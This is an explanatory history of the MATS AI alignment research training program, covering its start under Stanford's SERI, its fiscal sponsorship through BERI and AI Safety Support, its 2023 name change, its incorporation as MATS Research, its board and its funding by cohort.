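# How SERI MATS became the independent MATS program

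## How the program worked under the Stanford name, 2021 to spring 2023

MATS is a research training program for people who want to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers who mentor them. MATS originally stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" (ML for machine learning), so participants were called scholars, though the program now usually calls them fellows. It began in late 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford University group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, and was called SERI MATS for its first year and a half. It dropped the Stanford name during 2023, and its own charity, MATS Research, now runs it.

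Each run of the program is called a cohort and has several phases, whose lengths have varied. Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022), in *SERI MATS Program*, set out the plan for the third cohort, in the winter of 2022–23. Applicants applied to one or more mentors and answered each mentor's own selection questions, which could be quite hard. Those who got in trained online for six weeks, at ten to twenty hours a week. A smaller group then went to Berkeley, California, for two months of full-time research, from 3 January to 24 February 2023. There each scholar met a mentor for an hour or two a week and attended seminars or workshops two or three times a week. Some scholars could then continue for a two-month extension phase in Berkeley or possibly London, if their mentors approved.

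The organizers considered mentors' time the program's scarcest resource, and before the second cohort they wrote that they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Besides an hour or two of a mentor's time each week, the program provided office space, housing, stipends, visas and teaching assistants, which required a legal entity with a bank account to rent, hire and pay. SERI gave the program its name, but other organizations made most of the payments.

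### The trial of 2021 and the first three cohorts

Oliver Zhang, Evan Hubinger and Victor Warlop announced the program on 5 December 2021 in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. By then a trial had been running for six weeks, with Hubinger, an alignment researcher, as the only mentor. The organizers had found participants without an open call, by asking the mentors of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, for recommendations and interviewing the people they recommended.

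During the trial, scholars were paid for ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote a clearer and fuller version of an existing piece of research, usually a forum post. Hubinger then judged these pieces to decide who would go on to two months of original research on a problem he had listed. The program was meant for people who had finished a reading group on AI safety and had no obvious way to go from there to doing the research as a job.

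The second cohort, in the summer of 2022, had an open application and six mentors. Its scholars spent four weeks reading and discussing online, then two weeks on a "research sprint" that tested how well scholar and mentor suited each other, and then eight weeks working in Berkeley, from late July to mid-September. For the third cohort the organizers listed seventeen mentors, and Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith had by then joined Warlop in signing the call for applications. The program, which had started little more than a year earlier as one researcher's reading list, now had its own staff and a possible second site abroad, but it still used the name of a small Stanford initiative.

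### What SERI was within Stanford

SERI was only a year and a half old when the trial began. Stanford launched it in May 2020 under the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). Its leaders were Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, who directed Stanford's program in science, technology and society. The two taught an undergraduate course on preventing human extinction. Stanford's student group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, helped set up SERI. From the start, SERI relied on Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker (now Coefficient Giving), to fund its student projects.

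Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors from about a year later, describes SERI more precisely as a program within the Center for International Security and Cooperation, one of the institute's centers. SERI ran conferences, discussion groups, classes and a summer research fellowship. Its funding was limited. Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford, and grants and gifts supported his work; Founders Pledge suggested that $100,000 a year would cover part of his salary. SERI worked on AI along with pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change.

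SERI was a program inside a university center, so it presumably had no legal existence apart from Stanford, and a gift to SERI would legally have been a gift to the university. Stanford is a tax-exempt charity and can take such gifts. But a training program in Berkeley that took in scholars from anywhere, housed them and paid their expenses was awkward to run through a university's accounts. SERI had a partner outside Stanford for this kind of work, and their arrangement resembles what nonprofit lawyers call fiscal sponsorship.

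### How fiscal sponsorship works

In the United States, most gifts are tax-deductible only if they go to an organization with 501(c)(3) status, named after the section of the tax code that exempts charities. A new project can apply for that status, which means incorporating, forming a board, paying fees and waiting for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to approve the application. Or it can find a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages money on the project's behalf.

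Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a guide for new nonprofits, explains how fiscal sponsorship works. The project and the sponsor sign a written agreement that covers their duties, the fee, financial reporting and the terms of exit. Donors then pay the sponsor, which holds the money and either spends it on the project's work or hands it over in portions, as the agreement provides. The sponsor answers to the IRS for how the money is used, and it can lose its own tax exemption if it supervises badly and the project spends donations on something that is not charitable. The sponsor therefore keeps legal control of the funds, however much freedom it gives the project's leaders day to day.

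The type of fiscal sponsorship determines who employs a project's staff. Under Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project becomes a program of the sponsor, and the two are a single legal entity, according to Trust for Conservation Innovation's white paper *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2014). The project's leaders and staff become the sponsor's employees, and the sponsor bears full legal liability for what they do. Under Model C, the project remains a separate body and manages its own activities, legal affairs and finances. The sponsor collects donations and passes them on as grants, and the project must report how it spends them. Northeastern University School of Law puts the sponsor's usual fee at 10 to 15 percent for Model A and 4 to 9 percent for Model C.

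Because the fee is a percentage, a project pays its sponsor more as it grows, while many of the costs of running an independent charity stay fixed. Trust for Conservation Innovation therefore expects independence to be cheaper for some large projects, but says many stay with their sponsors because they like to leave the administration to someone else.

### Who did what for SERI MATS

SERI's outside partner was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which is not part of Stanford despite the similar name. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes it as a US public charity that gives free services to university groups working on existential risk. Andrew Critch, who was also one of the third cohort's seventeen mentors, founded it in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath had run it since 2020. In a 2023 call for applicants, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, the charity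 offered help that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", such as equipment, software, food and an Uber account. Stanford already had the tax exemption that a fiscal sponsor typically provides, but BERI could add the ability to spend money quickly and on unusual things.

BERI handled grant money for SERI before MATS existed. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave BERI a grant to pay the stipends of SERI's summer research fellows. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* also records a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the first half of that year, with BERI as the receiving charity, although the wiki marks the entry as needing attention. The MATS organizers therefore did not have to create a new arrangement. Zhang, Hubinger and Warlop thanked Open Philanthropy for a grant and "Sawyer from BERI" for help with the finances.

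Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS itself also went to BERI. It funded the first cohort in November 2021 through grants to BERI "to support its collaboration with" SERI. It used nearly the same words when it funded the second cohort in April 2022 and the third that November, each time with a larger sum.

Scholars' stipends had a separate source, at least for the third cohort. *SERI MATS Program* states that "SERI itself cannot provide any funding". The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on the long-run future, would instead pay each scholar $6,000 for completing the training phase and $16,000 for completing the research phase. The organizers had offered the same sums for the summer of 2022 without naming the payer. They gave no reason why SERI could not pay. Their statement concerns stipends and does not show that the university had a rule against funding the program.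 Still, it is the plainest statement from the Stanford period that the money came from elsewhere. In the same post, the organizers called MATS a "joint initiative" of SERI and BERI, which suggests that BERI did more than keep the books.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, managed the work there. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* records an October 2022 grant to Conjecture for office space and operations support, so that scholars from a cohort that had started in Berkeley could continue in London. This was probably the summer cohort, since the third had not yet begun. Conjecture received another grant for its collaboration with SERI on MATS in 2023. Kidd and his co-authors also credited Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, with support, without specifying what kind.

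AI Safety Support, another nonprofit in the field, became involved at the end of this period. When Open Philanthropy funded the fourth cohort (summer 2023) through BERI, it noted that it had made a separate grant to AI Safety Support for the same cohort. Its grants for the three earlier cohorts contain no such note. The program's funding therefore came mainly through BERI throughout the Stanford years.

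It is less certain whether BERI was formally the program's fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy wrote of a "collaboration", and no published agreement between BERI and SERI shows which model, if any, they intended. In a later job advertisement, BERI described its business as "operational support and fiscal sponsorship" for university groups and other projects. The verifiable facts most resemble Model A, because BERI received the grants and, in 2023, employed the people who ran the program. However, it may not have charged the usual fee, since it said it offered its services to university groups for free.

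### Whether Stanford ever employed the staff or held the money

Nothing suggests that Stanford ever held the program's main budget. All of Open Philanthropy's known grants for the first three cohorts went to BERI or Conjecture, and the Long-Term Future Fund provided stipends. Open Philanthropy did fund SERI's campus work through Stanford. In 2021 it granted SERI $1.5 million over two years for student education about global catastrophic risks, to cover fellowships, career development, a speaker series and faculty support. No published accounts rule out that some of this grant paid for an organizer's hours on MATS.

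Employment is harder to establish. The best evidence is BERI's tax return for 2023, and Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* includes a copy. BERI listed Kidd and Smith as employees working forty hours a week, each titled co-director of the MATS program. MATS was BERI's largest program that year, and BERI reported it separately from its university collaborations, including the one with Stanford. But the return also covers the months of 2023 after the period described here, and BERI signed it only in November 2024, long after MATS had dropped the Stanford name, so the separate listing may partly reflect hindsight.

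There is less evidence for 2022. In that year's return, which Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* summarizes, BERI reported seventeen employees and named Stanford among its university collaborations, but did not list MATS under its own heading. Kidd and Smith are not among the people whose pay BERI disclosed, but charities need to name only their officers and best-paid employees, so either man could have been on the payroll for part of the year or at a lower salary. In July 2022, Bernath, posting as sawyer (2022), wrote in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* that everyone BERI had hired in the previous three years was "embedded at some particular research group". An organizer of SERI MATS on BERI's payroll would fit that description well.

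Stanford may have employed someone who worked on the program. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) had paid positions at the university, such as a fellowship it advertised with a start date of September 2023. No published source establishes who employed the organizers in 2021 and 2022, or whether all of them had an employer. Zhang and Warlop wrote on SERI's behalf, but they could have done so as students, volunteers, or employees of Stanford or BERI.

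## The change of name in 2023 and the reasons on record

The organizers of SERI MATS dropped the Stanford name between 6 June and 20 October 2023, during the program's fourth cohort or soon after. No announcement of the change has been found, and neither the organizers nor SERI seem to have given a public reason for it. The evidence for the date comes from the wording of calls for applicants, a job advertisement, a few messages and interviews, and grants from the program's main funder.

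### From SERI MATS to MATS

In October 2022, Kidd, Warlop and Smith announced in *SERI MATS Program* that SERI had opened applications for the third cohort. The April 2023 call for the fourth cohort kept SERI in the program's name and described MATS as a "joint initiative" of SERI and BERI, with support from Conjecture and AI Safety Support. A job advertisement still used the name SERI MATS on 6 June 2023, during the fourth cohort's online training, which ran from 5 to 30 June.

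Applications for the next cohort, in winter 2023–24, opened on 20 October. The organizers invited people to apply to "MATS (previously SERI MATS)" and no longer described the program as a joint initiative. Apart from the old name in brackets, they did not mention SERI or BERI. The only backer they named was AI Safety Support, which would pay the stipends.

The new name soon appeared elsewhere. On 25 October Kidd recorded an interview for *Accelerated training to become an AI safety researcher*, an episode of the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show podcast, and the episode notes also use "previously" when giving the old name. In December Kidd, Smith and four colleagues published a retrospective on the summer cohort and wrote "formerly SERI MATS". The retrospective called the group the fourth cohort of MATS, although its scholars had applied when the program's name still included SERI.

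On 3 November, Rocket Drew, the program's community manager, advertised the winter cohort on a mailing list about discrete mathematics and algorithms. *ML/AI Safety Research Program* (Drew, 2023) linked to a website under the new name, but Drew signed it with an email address at the old SERI MATS domain. The address is only weak evidence that SERI was still involved in the program, because replacing a domain takes more work than editing a heading.

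### How SERI disappeared from the grants

A program can change its name without changing its partners, so Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions are better evidence than the name of who the partners were. Open Philanthropy usually stated whom the recipient was working with.

From the first grant in November 2021 until June 2023, that partner was always SERI, whether the money went to BERI, AI Safety Support or Conjecture. From the third cohort on, Open Philanthropy wrote of "SERI's" program, as if SERI owned it, including for its June 2023 grant to BERI and its grants to AI Safety Support that month.

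Five months later, Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions no longer mentioned SERI. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy funded BERI for "its collaboration with AI Safety Support", and its matching grant to AI Safety Support named BERI as the partner. Good Ventures, which pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, listed the June grant as *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023) and the November one as *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*.

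Open Philanthropy had already funded AI Safety Support for the third cohort, although its description of BERI's grant for that cohort does not mention this. Both charities were therefore working on the program well before the name changed, and no new partner took SERI's place when it left. By May 2024, Open Philanthropy no longer mentioned a partnership and described its grant to AI Safety Support as funding "to support" the program (Open Philanthropy, 2024).

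Open Philanthropy wrote these descriptions, probably drawing on proposals that the applicants had written some months earlier, so the June grants may reflect the situation in the spring. It also revised some descriptions later. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, which describes the second cohort's funding, it updated the amount in January 2023, nine months after the award. The grants are good evidence that SERI was no longer a formal partner by late 2023, but they do not establish the month in which the partnership ended.

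The sources also don't show who ended the partnership. SERI may have withdrawn, the organizers may have left, or both sides may have agreed to end it. SERI had not shut down, since it advertised a fellowship at Stanford starting in September 2023.

### What the organizers have said

The December retrospective explains at length how MATS chose mentors, why it made the application so hard and what it would change for the winter. It gives no reason for the new name, and mentions the change only with the words "formerly SERI".

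Kidd gave the fullest account of the program's early history in a February 2026 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety. He had been one of five participants in the pilot, during which he visited Berkeley, met the organizers and gave them recommendations. They invited him to help run the next cohort, and then, in his words, "they ended up leaving". Zhang left to co-found another AI safety organization with Dan Hendrycks, a researcher who also mentored for MATS. Warlop stayed to help run one more program. Smith joined soon after Kidd, and the two had run MATS since then.

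Kidd called this "the standard startup story". His account covers how the leadership changed hands, but not why the program stopped using SERI's name. He also discussed why MATS had survived when many projects started in the well-funded summer of 2022 had not. He credited its insistence on ordinary institutional safeguards, such as a human resources department and a community health policy, and its committee of expert advisers, modeled on the people Open Philanthropy would consult. He did not list independence from Stanford. This is weak evidence about motive, since nobody asked him about the separation, but he evidently did not consider it a turning point.

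### Reasons the circumstances suggest

Without a stated reason, any explanation for the change is an inference from the program's circumstances. Several of those circumstances made the Stanford name a poor fit, although a program can keep a name that fits poorly for years.

SERI could not pay the stipends, and the program had relied on outside money from the start. The organizers knew this before 2023 and still used SERI's name in three calls for applicants. Money is the most obvious possible reason for the change of name, but it does not seem to explain why the change came in 2023.

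The program's location doesn't explain the timing of the name change any better. A Stanford label could mislead applicants about where they would live and whom they would meet, since the work was in Berkeley and London. But *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the call for the second cohort, already promised events with the Bay Area's alignment researchers, and the London extension, which Open Philanthropy funded, also began under the old name.

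At most about a third of the summer 2023 scholars could have been Stanford students, since the organizers reported that only about a third were students at all. Ten of the sixty scholars took part remotely. Training mostly outsiders might have led the university group or the program to question why they were connected, though this too had been true from the start. All five participants in the pilot came through an online course set up by a group in Cambridge, England, and Kidd was finishing a doctorate in Queensland.

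The legal arrangement made a separation easy but not necessary. As far as the known records show, dropping SERI did not require anyone to move a bank account or transfer employees out of the university, because the grants and staff were already outside Stanford. But BERI existed mainly to help university groups, and MATS was a natural client because of its link to Stanford. If anything, that was a mild reason to keep SERI's name while BERI held the money.

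The change of leadership is the closest match for the date of the new name. Zhang and Warlop had announced the program on SERI's behalf. Warlop was still signing for it in October 2022, but if he stayed for only one more program, as Kidd recalled, the summer 2023 cohort was probably the first that neither he nor Zhang helped to run. The retrospective does not list him as an author. New leaders with no post at SERI would have had less reason to keep its name. However, the organizers still used that name in their April 2023 call, when Kidd and Smith were already in charge. Kidd had also done independent alignment research for SERI, according to his biography on the MATS website. No source connects the departures with the new name.

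The circumstances make it likely that the organizers were updating the name to match an arrangement that had existed for a year or more. Why they did so in 2023 is unknown. The new application round in October was a convenient time, since they had to write a new call anyway, but convenience may explain all of the timing or very little of it. Nothing on record suggests a dispute with Stanford.

### What the letters stand for

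The meaning of the remaining four letters has changed twice. Zhang, Hubinger and Warlop began with "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", which accurately described people studying the theory of alignment under one theorist. By the time of Drew's message in November 2023, the name had become "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". The ampersand separates "alignment" from "theory", which leaves room for work on alignment that is not theoretical.

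Much of the work was no longer theoretical. In the summer of 2023, about a third of the scholars' final projects concerned evaluations and demonstrations, which test what AI models can do or show how they might misbehave. Another fifth were in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. When a reader worried that this left too little room for speculative research, Kidd replied that MATS was "principally a program for prosaic AI alignment at the moment", meaning alignment research on the kinds of systems that companies already build. The old phrase "Alignment Theory" had clearly become too narrow, but the organizers did not explain the ampersand in the new name, so its connection with this shift is an inference.

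The program was also expanding beyond alignment. Open Philanthropy described its field as AI alignment in June 2023, and as alignment, interpretability and governance (the study of how laws and institutions should control AI) in November. The organizers took longer to settle on a description. Their October call still used "AI alignment", and Drew wrote "AI safety" two weeks later.

Security came later. *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the March 2025 call for applications, listed alignment, security and governance. By December 2025, MATS had put online a summary of its *Summer 2025* cohort that described the research as covering alignment, transparency and security. MATS then put those three words in its name, which now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security".

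The organizers seem to have made that change in 2026. The notes for BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, another podcast interview with Kidd, give the older expansion, and Kidd's *Talks & Presentations* dates the episode to 30 January 2026. A podcast host may keep using an old name for a while, so this is only a rough earliest date for the change. By November Kidd was using the new expansion in his profile on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. The Alignment Forum's topic page *SERI MATS* also uses it, though the page's address still contains the Stanford group's name.

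Open Philanthropy still used the name "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" when it made grants directly to the new charity, in *MATS Research MATS Program 6.0 7.0*, so the new charity did not prompt the change. The program's name, its legal home and what "MATS" stood for therefore changed at three different times.

No published statement gives a reason for the latest expansion of the acronym either. Some of the old words had become awkward, because the program had started to call its scholars fellows and theory was a small part of their work. "Transparency" probably covers interpretability, since both terms refer to making a model's workings visible. By keeping the same four letters, the program also avoided having to make itself known again under another name.

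The new name leaves out some of the program's work. It omits governance, although *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists it alongside alignment, interpretability and security. Kidd told Into AI Safety that the program had also supported research on whether digital minds could be sentient and on totalitarian uses of AI, neither of which fits easily under the name's three nouns. When the host asked what was overhyped in AI safety, Kidd hesitantly answered "security and governance or something". He thought the market would supply most AI security, and that work on governance mattered only if the administration cared enough to adopt it. The answer was offhand, but it was odd for the head of a program that put "security" into its name in the same year, and it suggests that the organizers chose the word at least partly because it began with an S.

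## From fiscal sponsors to a charity with its own board

Dropping the Stanford name did not make MATS an independent organization. Its grants still went to BERI and AI Safety Support, the two charities that had handled its money under SERI. AI Safety Support received one as late as October 2024, although by then MATS had its own charity, with employees and a bank balance.

### Two sponsors after SERI

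MATS's *Financial Transparency*, a web page with its donations and legal documents, says that BERI was the fiscal sponsor of MATS Research Inc. "prior to 2024". This is the clearest account of BERI's role, which Open Philanthropy's word "collaboration" had left unclear. Taken literally, the statement covers only a few months, because MATS Research dates from 2023. The page probably uses the new charity's name to mean the program it took over, in which case BERI was also the sponsor during the Stanford years.

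BERI then sent the new charity $1,000 on 29 January 2024, presumably to test the transfer, and $499,000 four days later. Three more payments of about half a million dollars each followed, the last in March 2025. BERI may have been handing over what remained of earlier grants for the program, as a sponsor normally does when a project leaves, but MATS lists the payments as donations.

The change was less clear-cut at AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants to AI Safety Support in May 2024 for the sixth and seventh cohorts. A month later, Open Philanthropy made two more grants for the same cohorts directly to MATS Research. In October, it funded AI Safety Support again, with a grant that would let up to ten mentors and scholars continue their research, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*.

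The most likely reason for using two recipients is that AI Safety Support still paid the scholars. The organizers had said in their October 2023 call for applicants that it would provide the stipends. MATS Research also reported no grants to individuals in its 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces. That isn't conclusive, because the roughly $1 million the charity spent on "program specific expenses" could include some stipends.

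### AI Safety Support's pause and Ashgro

The October grant may seem odd, because AI Safety Support had supposedly closed. The organization had given newcomers to the field advice, free health coaching, a newsletter and an online chat group. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, had announced an "indefinite pause" and wasn't looking for offers of money. Hepburn was burnt out, and the organization had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had also paid stipends for MATS's third cohort. Hepburn learned only after announcing the pause that the fund was itself short of money. A private donor who could have paid for a year of AI Safety Support's work had held back, assuming that the fund was silent because it had doubts.

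Hepburn paused the services but kept the legal entity, an Australian charity called AI Safety Support Ltd. The charity also supported several other projects, and Hepburn said that this support would continue and that the pause should not affect them. MATS was very probably one of these projects, which would explain how the charity could still take a grant for MATS after pausing its own services.

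Hepburn's next venture, Ashgro, is a US public charity that specializes in this kind of support. It acts as fiscal sponsor to AI safety projects and does their accounting, grant management and personnel work. The donation site Every.org now lists *AI Safety Support* as a project "hosted at Ashgro Inc". Some of the 2024 money for MATS could therefore have passed through Ashgro. However, Open Philanthropy named only AI Safety Support as the recipient, and no record lists MATS as an Ashgro project.

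MATS was too big to be a typical Ashgro client. Ashgro aims at projects too small to justify their own charity and usually charges them 5 to 10 percent of their revenue. That fee would have been between $170,000 and $340,000 on Open Philanthropy's June 2024 grants to MATS Research alone. MATS Research spent about $47,000 on outside accountants and lawyers in all of 2024. Comparing these figures overstates the savings from independence, because a charity must also pay its own staff to do what a sponsor's staff would have done, and BERI may have charged MATS little or nothing. The organizers have not said whether cost influenced their decision to incorporate.

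### How MATS Research took shape

MATS has put online the four documents that record its creation as a US charity: its articles of incorporation, filed with a state; its bylaws, or internal rules; its Form 1023, the application for tax exemption; and the IRS determination letter granting that exemption. It has also posted its policies on whistleblowers and conflicts of interest.

The organizers formed MATS Research in California in 2023, the same year they dropped SERI's name, though it is unclear which happened first. For 2023 the charity filed only a Form 990-N, a short electronic notice for organizations that normally take in $50,000 a year or less. Its later accounts likewise show that it had no assets on 1 January 2024. So MATS Research existed legally in 2023, but BERI still employed its future directors and held the program's money.

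MATS Research became a working organization over the following months. The first $3 million from Open Philanthropy arrived on 11 June 2024 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Community foundations generally give to recognized public charities, so the IRS had probably issued MATS Research's determination letter by then. For 2024 it filed a full Form 990, the detailed annual return that larger charities must make public, and reported 27 employees over the year. Independent accountants audited its books.

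### Who controls the charity

As the program's sponsor, BERI had ultimately been responsible for what MATS spent. In a separate corporation, the directors have that responsibility. According to the return that Siviq reproduces, MATS Research had three voting directors in 2024, all independent: Joshua Jacobson as president, Michael Aird as secretary and Abigail Olvera as treasurer. Each worked about an hour a week without pay. Kidd and Smith were full-time officers but apparently had no vote on the board.

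MATS Research also reported that it had no members or shareholders, that no outsider could appoint a director, and that the board's decisions needed nobody else's approval. Stanford, BERI and Open Philanthropy therefore had no formal power over the board. The directors probably elect their own successors, can remove one another, and hire and dismiss the chief executive, as directors usually do in a charity without members. The return confirms only that the board or a compensation committee must approve executives' pay before the first payment.

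An hour a week is little time to supervise a full-time staff. The directors did not receive the 2024 return before MATS Research filed it, and a co-executive director gave the final approval. This is legal, and many small charities do the same, but it suggests that the board left a lot to Kidd and Smith. A funder such as Open Philanthropy, which can decline to renew a grant, may well have had more practical influence over the program than its directors.

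### Kidd and Smith

Both men trained in physics, and Kidd had a doctorate in it. According to his biography on the MATS website, Smith had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, done research at CERN, and worked in operations for several organizations. He had also organized educational programs, including the Uncommon Sense Seminar. His time at Stanford gives MATS a personal link to the university, but there is no sign that he worked for SERI.

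Kidd and Smith were co-directors of the program while BERI employed them, then became co-executive directors of MATS Research. They do not seem to have published an account of how they shared the work, but the 2024 return lists Smith as the charity's principal officer and the keeper of its financial records. Kidd gave the interviews and describes his focus as expanding the field of AI safety, with particular attention to how organizations develop talent. Their pay was similar, at about $124,000 for Kidd and $113,000 for Smith.

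Early in 2026, MATS's staff page *Ryan Kidd* listed Kidd as co-executive director. By the autumn he was chief executive and president, and Smith was chief operating officer. The new titles fit the division of work that the return suggests, but they end the formal equality between the two, since a chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive. Jacobson, an unpaid director, had been president in 2024. MATS has not explained the changes in title. Kidd still writes on his personal website that he "co-leads" the organization, though he may not have updated the text.

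MATS now calls Kidd and Smith co-founders, although other people started the program and Kidd first joined it as a participant. The title makes more sense if it refers to MATS Research, the corporation formed in 2023, by which time they were in charge. It may also be a looser acknowledgment that they built most of what exists today. The organizers have not said which they mean, and a reader who knows only the current website could easily conclude that Kidd and Smith started the program.

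### The directors' other posts

Aird and Olvera are still on the board. Jacobson has left, and Connor Campbell and Buck Shlegeris have joined. All four have some connection with AI policy or AI safety, as their biographies on the MATS website show:

| Director | On the board in 2024 | Other posts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Aird | Yes | AI program director at Longview Philanthropy |
| Abigail (Abi) Olvera | Yes | Founder and executive director of DC Abundance; former US diplomat |
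| Connor Campbell | No | Chief executive of Hadrian Biodefence; chair of BlueDot Impact; board member of the London Initiative for Safe AI |
| Buck Shlegeris | No | Chief executive of Redwood Research; board member of the Alignment Research Center |

Aird's job at Longview Philanthropy is the closest tie to a funder. Longview advises wealthy donors and makes grants, and AI is one of its main areas. MATS does not name it as a donor, but some gifts reached MATS through Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable, which manage giving accounts for individuals. MATS does not identify the donors behind those gifts or any advisers they had. There is no evidence that Aird was involved in any gift. Kidd recommends grants from Manifund's money as one of its regrantors, and Manifund has passed small sums to MATS.

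Shlegeris runs Redwood, a research organization in the field that MATS supplies with new researchers. Redwood could gain from decisions about which research the program supports, or from getting to know potential hires early. Campbell chairs BlueDot Impact, whose introductory courses on AI safety brought several MATS staff members into the field. A board without such connections would be easier to call independent, but it would know less about the work it has to judge.

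According to its 2024 return, MATS has a conflict-of-interest policy that requires directors and others concerned to disclose any actual or potential financial interest, then leave the room while the board decides whether a conflict exists. If it does, the board may look for an alternative to the transaction. If there is no better option, the board decides whether the transaction is fair and in the organization's interest. MATS also reported that it requires yearly disclosures and monitors compliance.

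These rules suit a contract or a grant, where someone stands to gain money. They are less useful against the subtler risk that directors favor the kind of research their own organizations do, because a preference for a research agenda is not a financial interest and a director could hold it sincerely.

### The London Initiative for Safe AI and the UK company

Kidd and Smith were setting up a second organization while MATS moved away from SERI. Until 2023, MATS had relied on Conjecture for its London offices, and Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* shows that the company received money for the third cohort's extension as late as April of that year. In September 2023, Kidd and Smith helped open the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research center. MATS says LISA is meant to provide space for AI safety researchers and organizations in London and to let MATS scholars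 continue their projects there.

*Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, explained why the center was in London. The city was the only place outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and British immigration rules were easier for visiting researchers than American ones. Besides the MATS extension, the center housed Apollo Research, Leap Labs, BlueDot Impact and the ARENA training program. It charged long-term residents to cover its costs.

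Kidd and Smith belonged to the LISA team and helped to write the announcement, which described setting up a legal structure to receive grants as a distraction from research. LISA planned to become a fiscal sponsor so that new groups would not have to do this. The announcement is the closest the two men have come to publishing a view on sponsorship, and that view is favorable, at least for small and new organizations. In the same year, they set up a charity so that their own program would not need a sponsor.

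LISA has always been legally separate from MATS. It was formed as a company on 19 June 2023 and registered as a charity on 14 January 2025, according to *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, its entry in the Charity Commission's public register for England and Wales. Kidd is a trustee, but Smith, a co-founder, is not. Campbell became a trustee on 19 March 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. He and Kidd therefore have duties to both organizations, which could conflict if MATS rents space from LISA or if both apply to the same funder. Open Philanthropy has supported both, and its *London Initiative for Safe AI — London Coworking Space* records a two-year grant for the center.

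MATS later built its own British operation. It reported one office and two employees in Europe for 2024, and it now has a separate company, MATS Research UK Ltd. The American charity is the company's only member and guarantor, so it controls the company without owning shares. One of the company's directors joined MATS as its second employee in Britain and is also a director of the UK arm of Goodfire, an AI interpretability company.

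The UK company is much younger than the American charity. MATS probably set it up in the late spring of 2026. Britain numbers new companies roughly in order, and the company's number, 17234700, falls between those of two unrelated firms, Mataki Ltd, registered on 18 March 2026, and MAT SPACE LTD, registered on 6 July. That summer a new member of the London staff introduced pensions and benefits for the British employees.

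## Money and size before and after the separation

MATS hardly grew in the year after it dropped the Stanford name, and then it grew quickly. It had 60 scholars in summer 2023, 63 in winter 2023–24 and about 90 in summer 2024, and it planned for 120 in summer 2026. Open Philanthropy provided most of the funding, so its grants are the best available guide to what the program could afford.

### Scholars, mentors and grants by cohort

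Open Philanthropy spent $195,000 on the first cohort. In May 2025 it committed $23,648,000 over two years, more than a hundred times as much. The table lists its grants to BERI, AI Safety Support and MATS Research, and the size of each cohort.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Applicants | Open Philanthropy's grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, winter 2021–22 | 5 | 1 | No open call | $195,000 to BERI (Nov. 2021) |
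| 2, summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | Unknown | $1,008,127 to BERI (Apr. 2022) |
| 3, winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | Unknown | $2,047,268 to BERI and $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support (Nov. 2022) |
| 4, summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 | $428,942 to BERI and $1,240,840 to AI Safety Support (June 2023) |
| 5, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 to 23 | 429 | $2,641,368 to BERI and $732,631 to AI Safety Support (Nov. 2023) |
| 6, summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | At least 1,220 | For cohorts 6 and 7 together: $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support (May 2024) and $3,382,029 to MATS Research (June 2024) |
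| 7, winter 2024–25 | 80 to 90 | Unknown | Unknown | As above, plus $660,000 to MATS Research for research expenses (Dec. 2024) |
| Extension, cohort not stated | Up to 10, with mentors | – | – | $709,567 to AI Safety Support (Oct. 2024) |
| 8, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | Unknown | $23,648,000 to MATS Research over two years (May 2025) |
| 9, winter 2025–26 | About 100 | Unknown | Unknown | Presumably the two-year grant |
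| 10, summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | Unknown | Presumably the two-year grant |
| 11, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Presumably the two-year grant |

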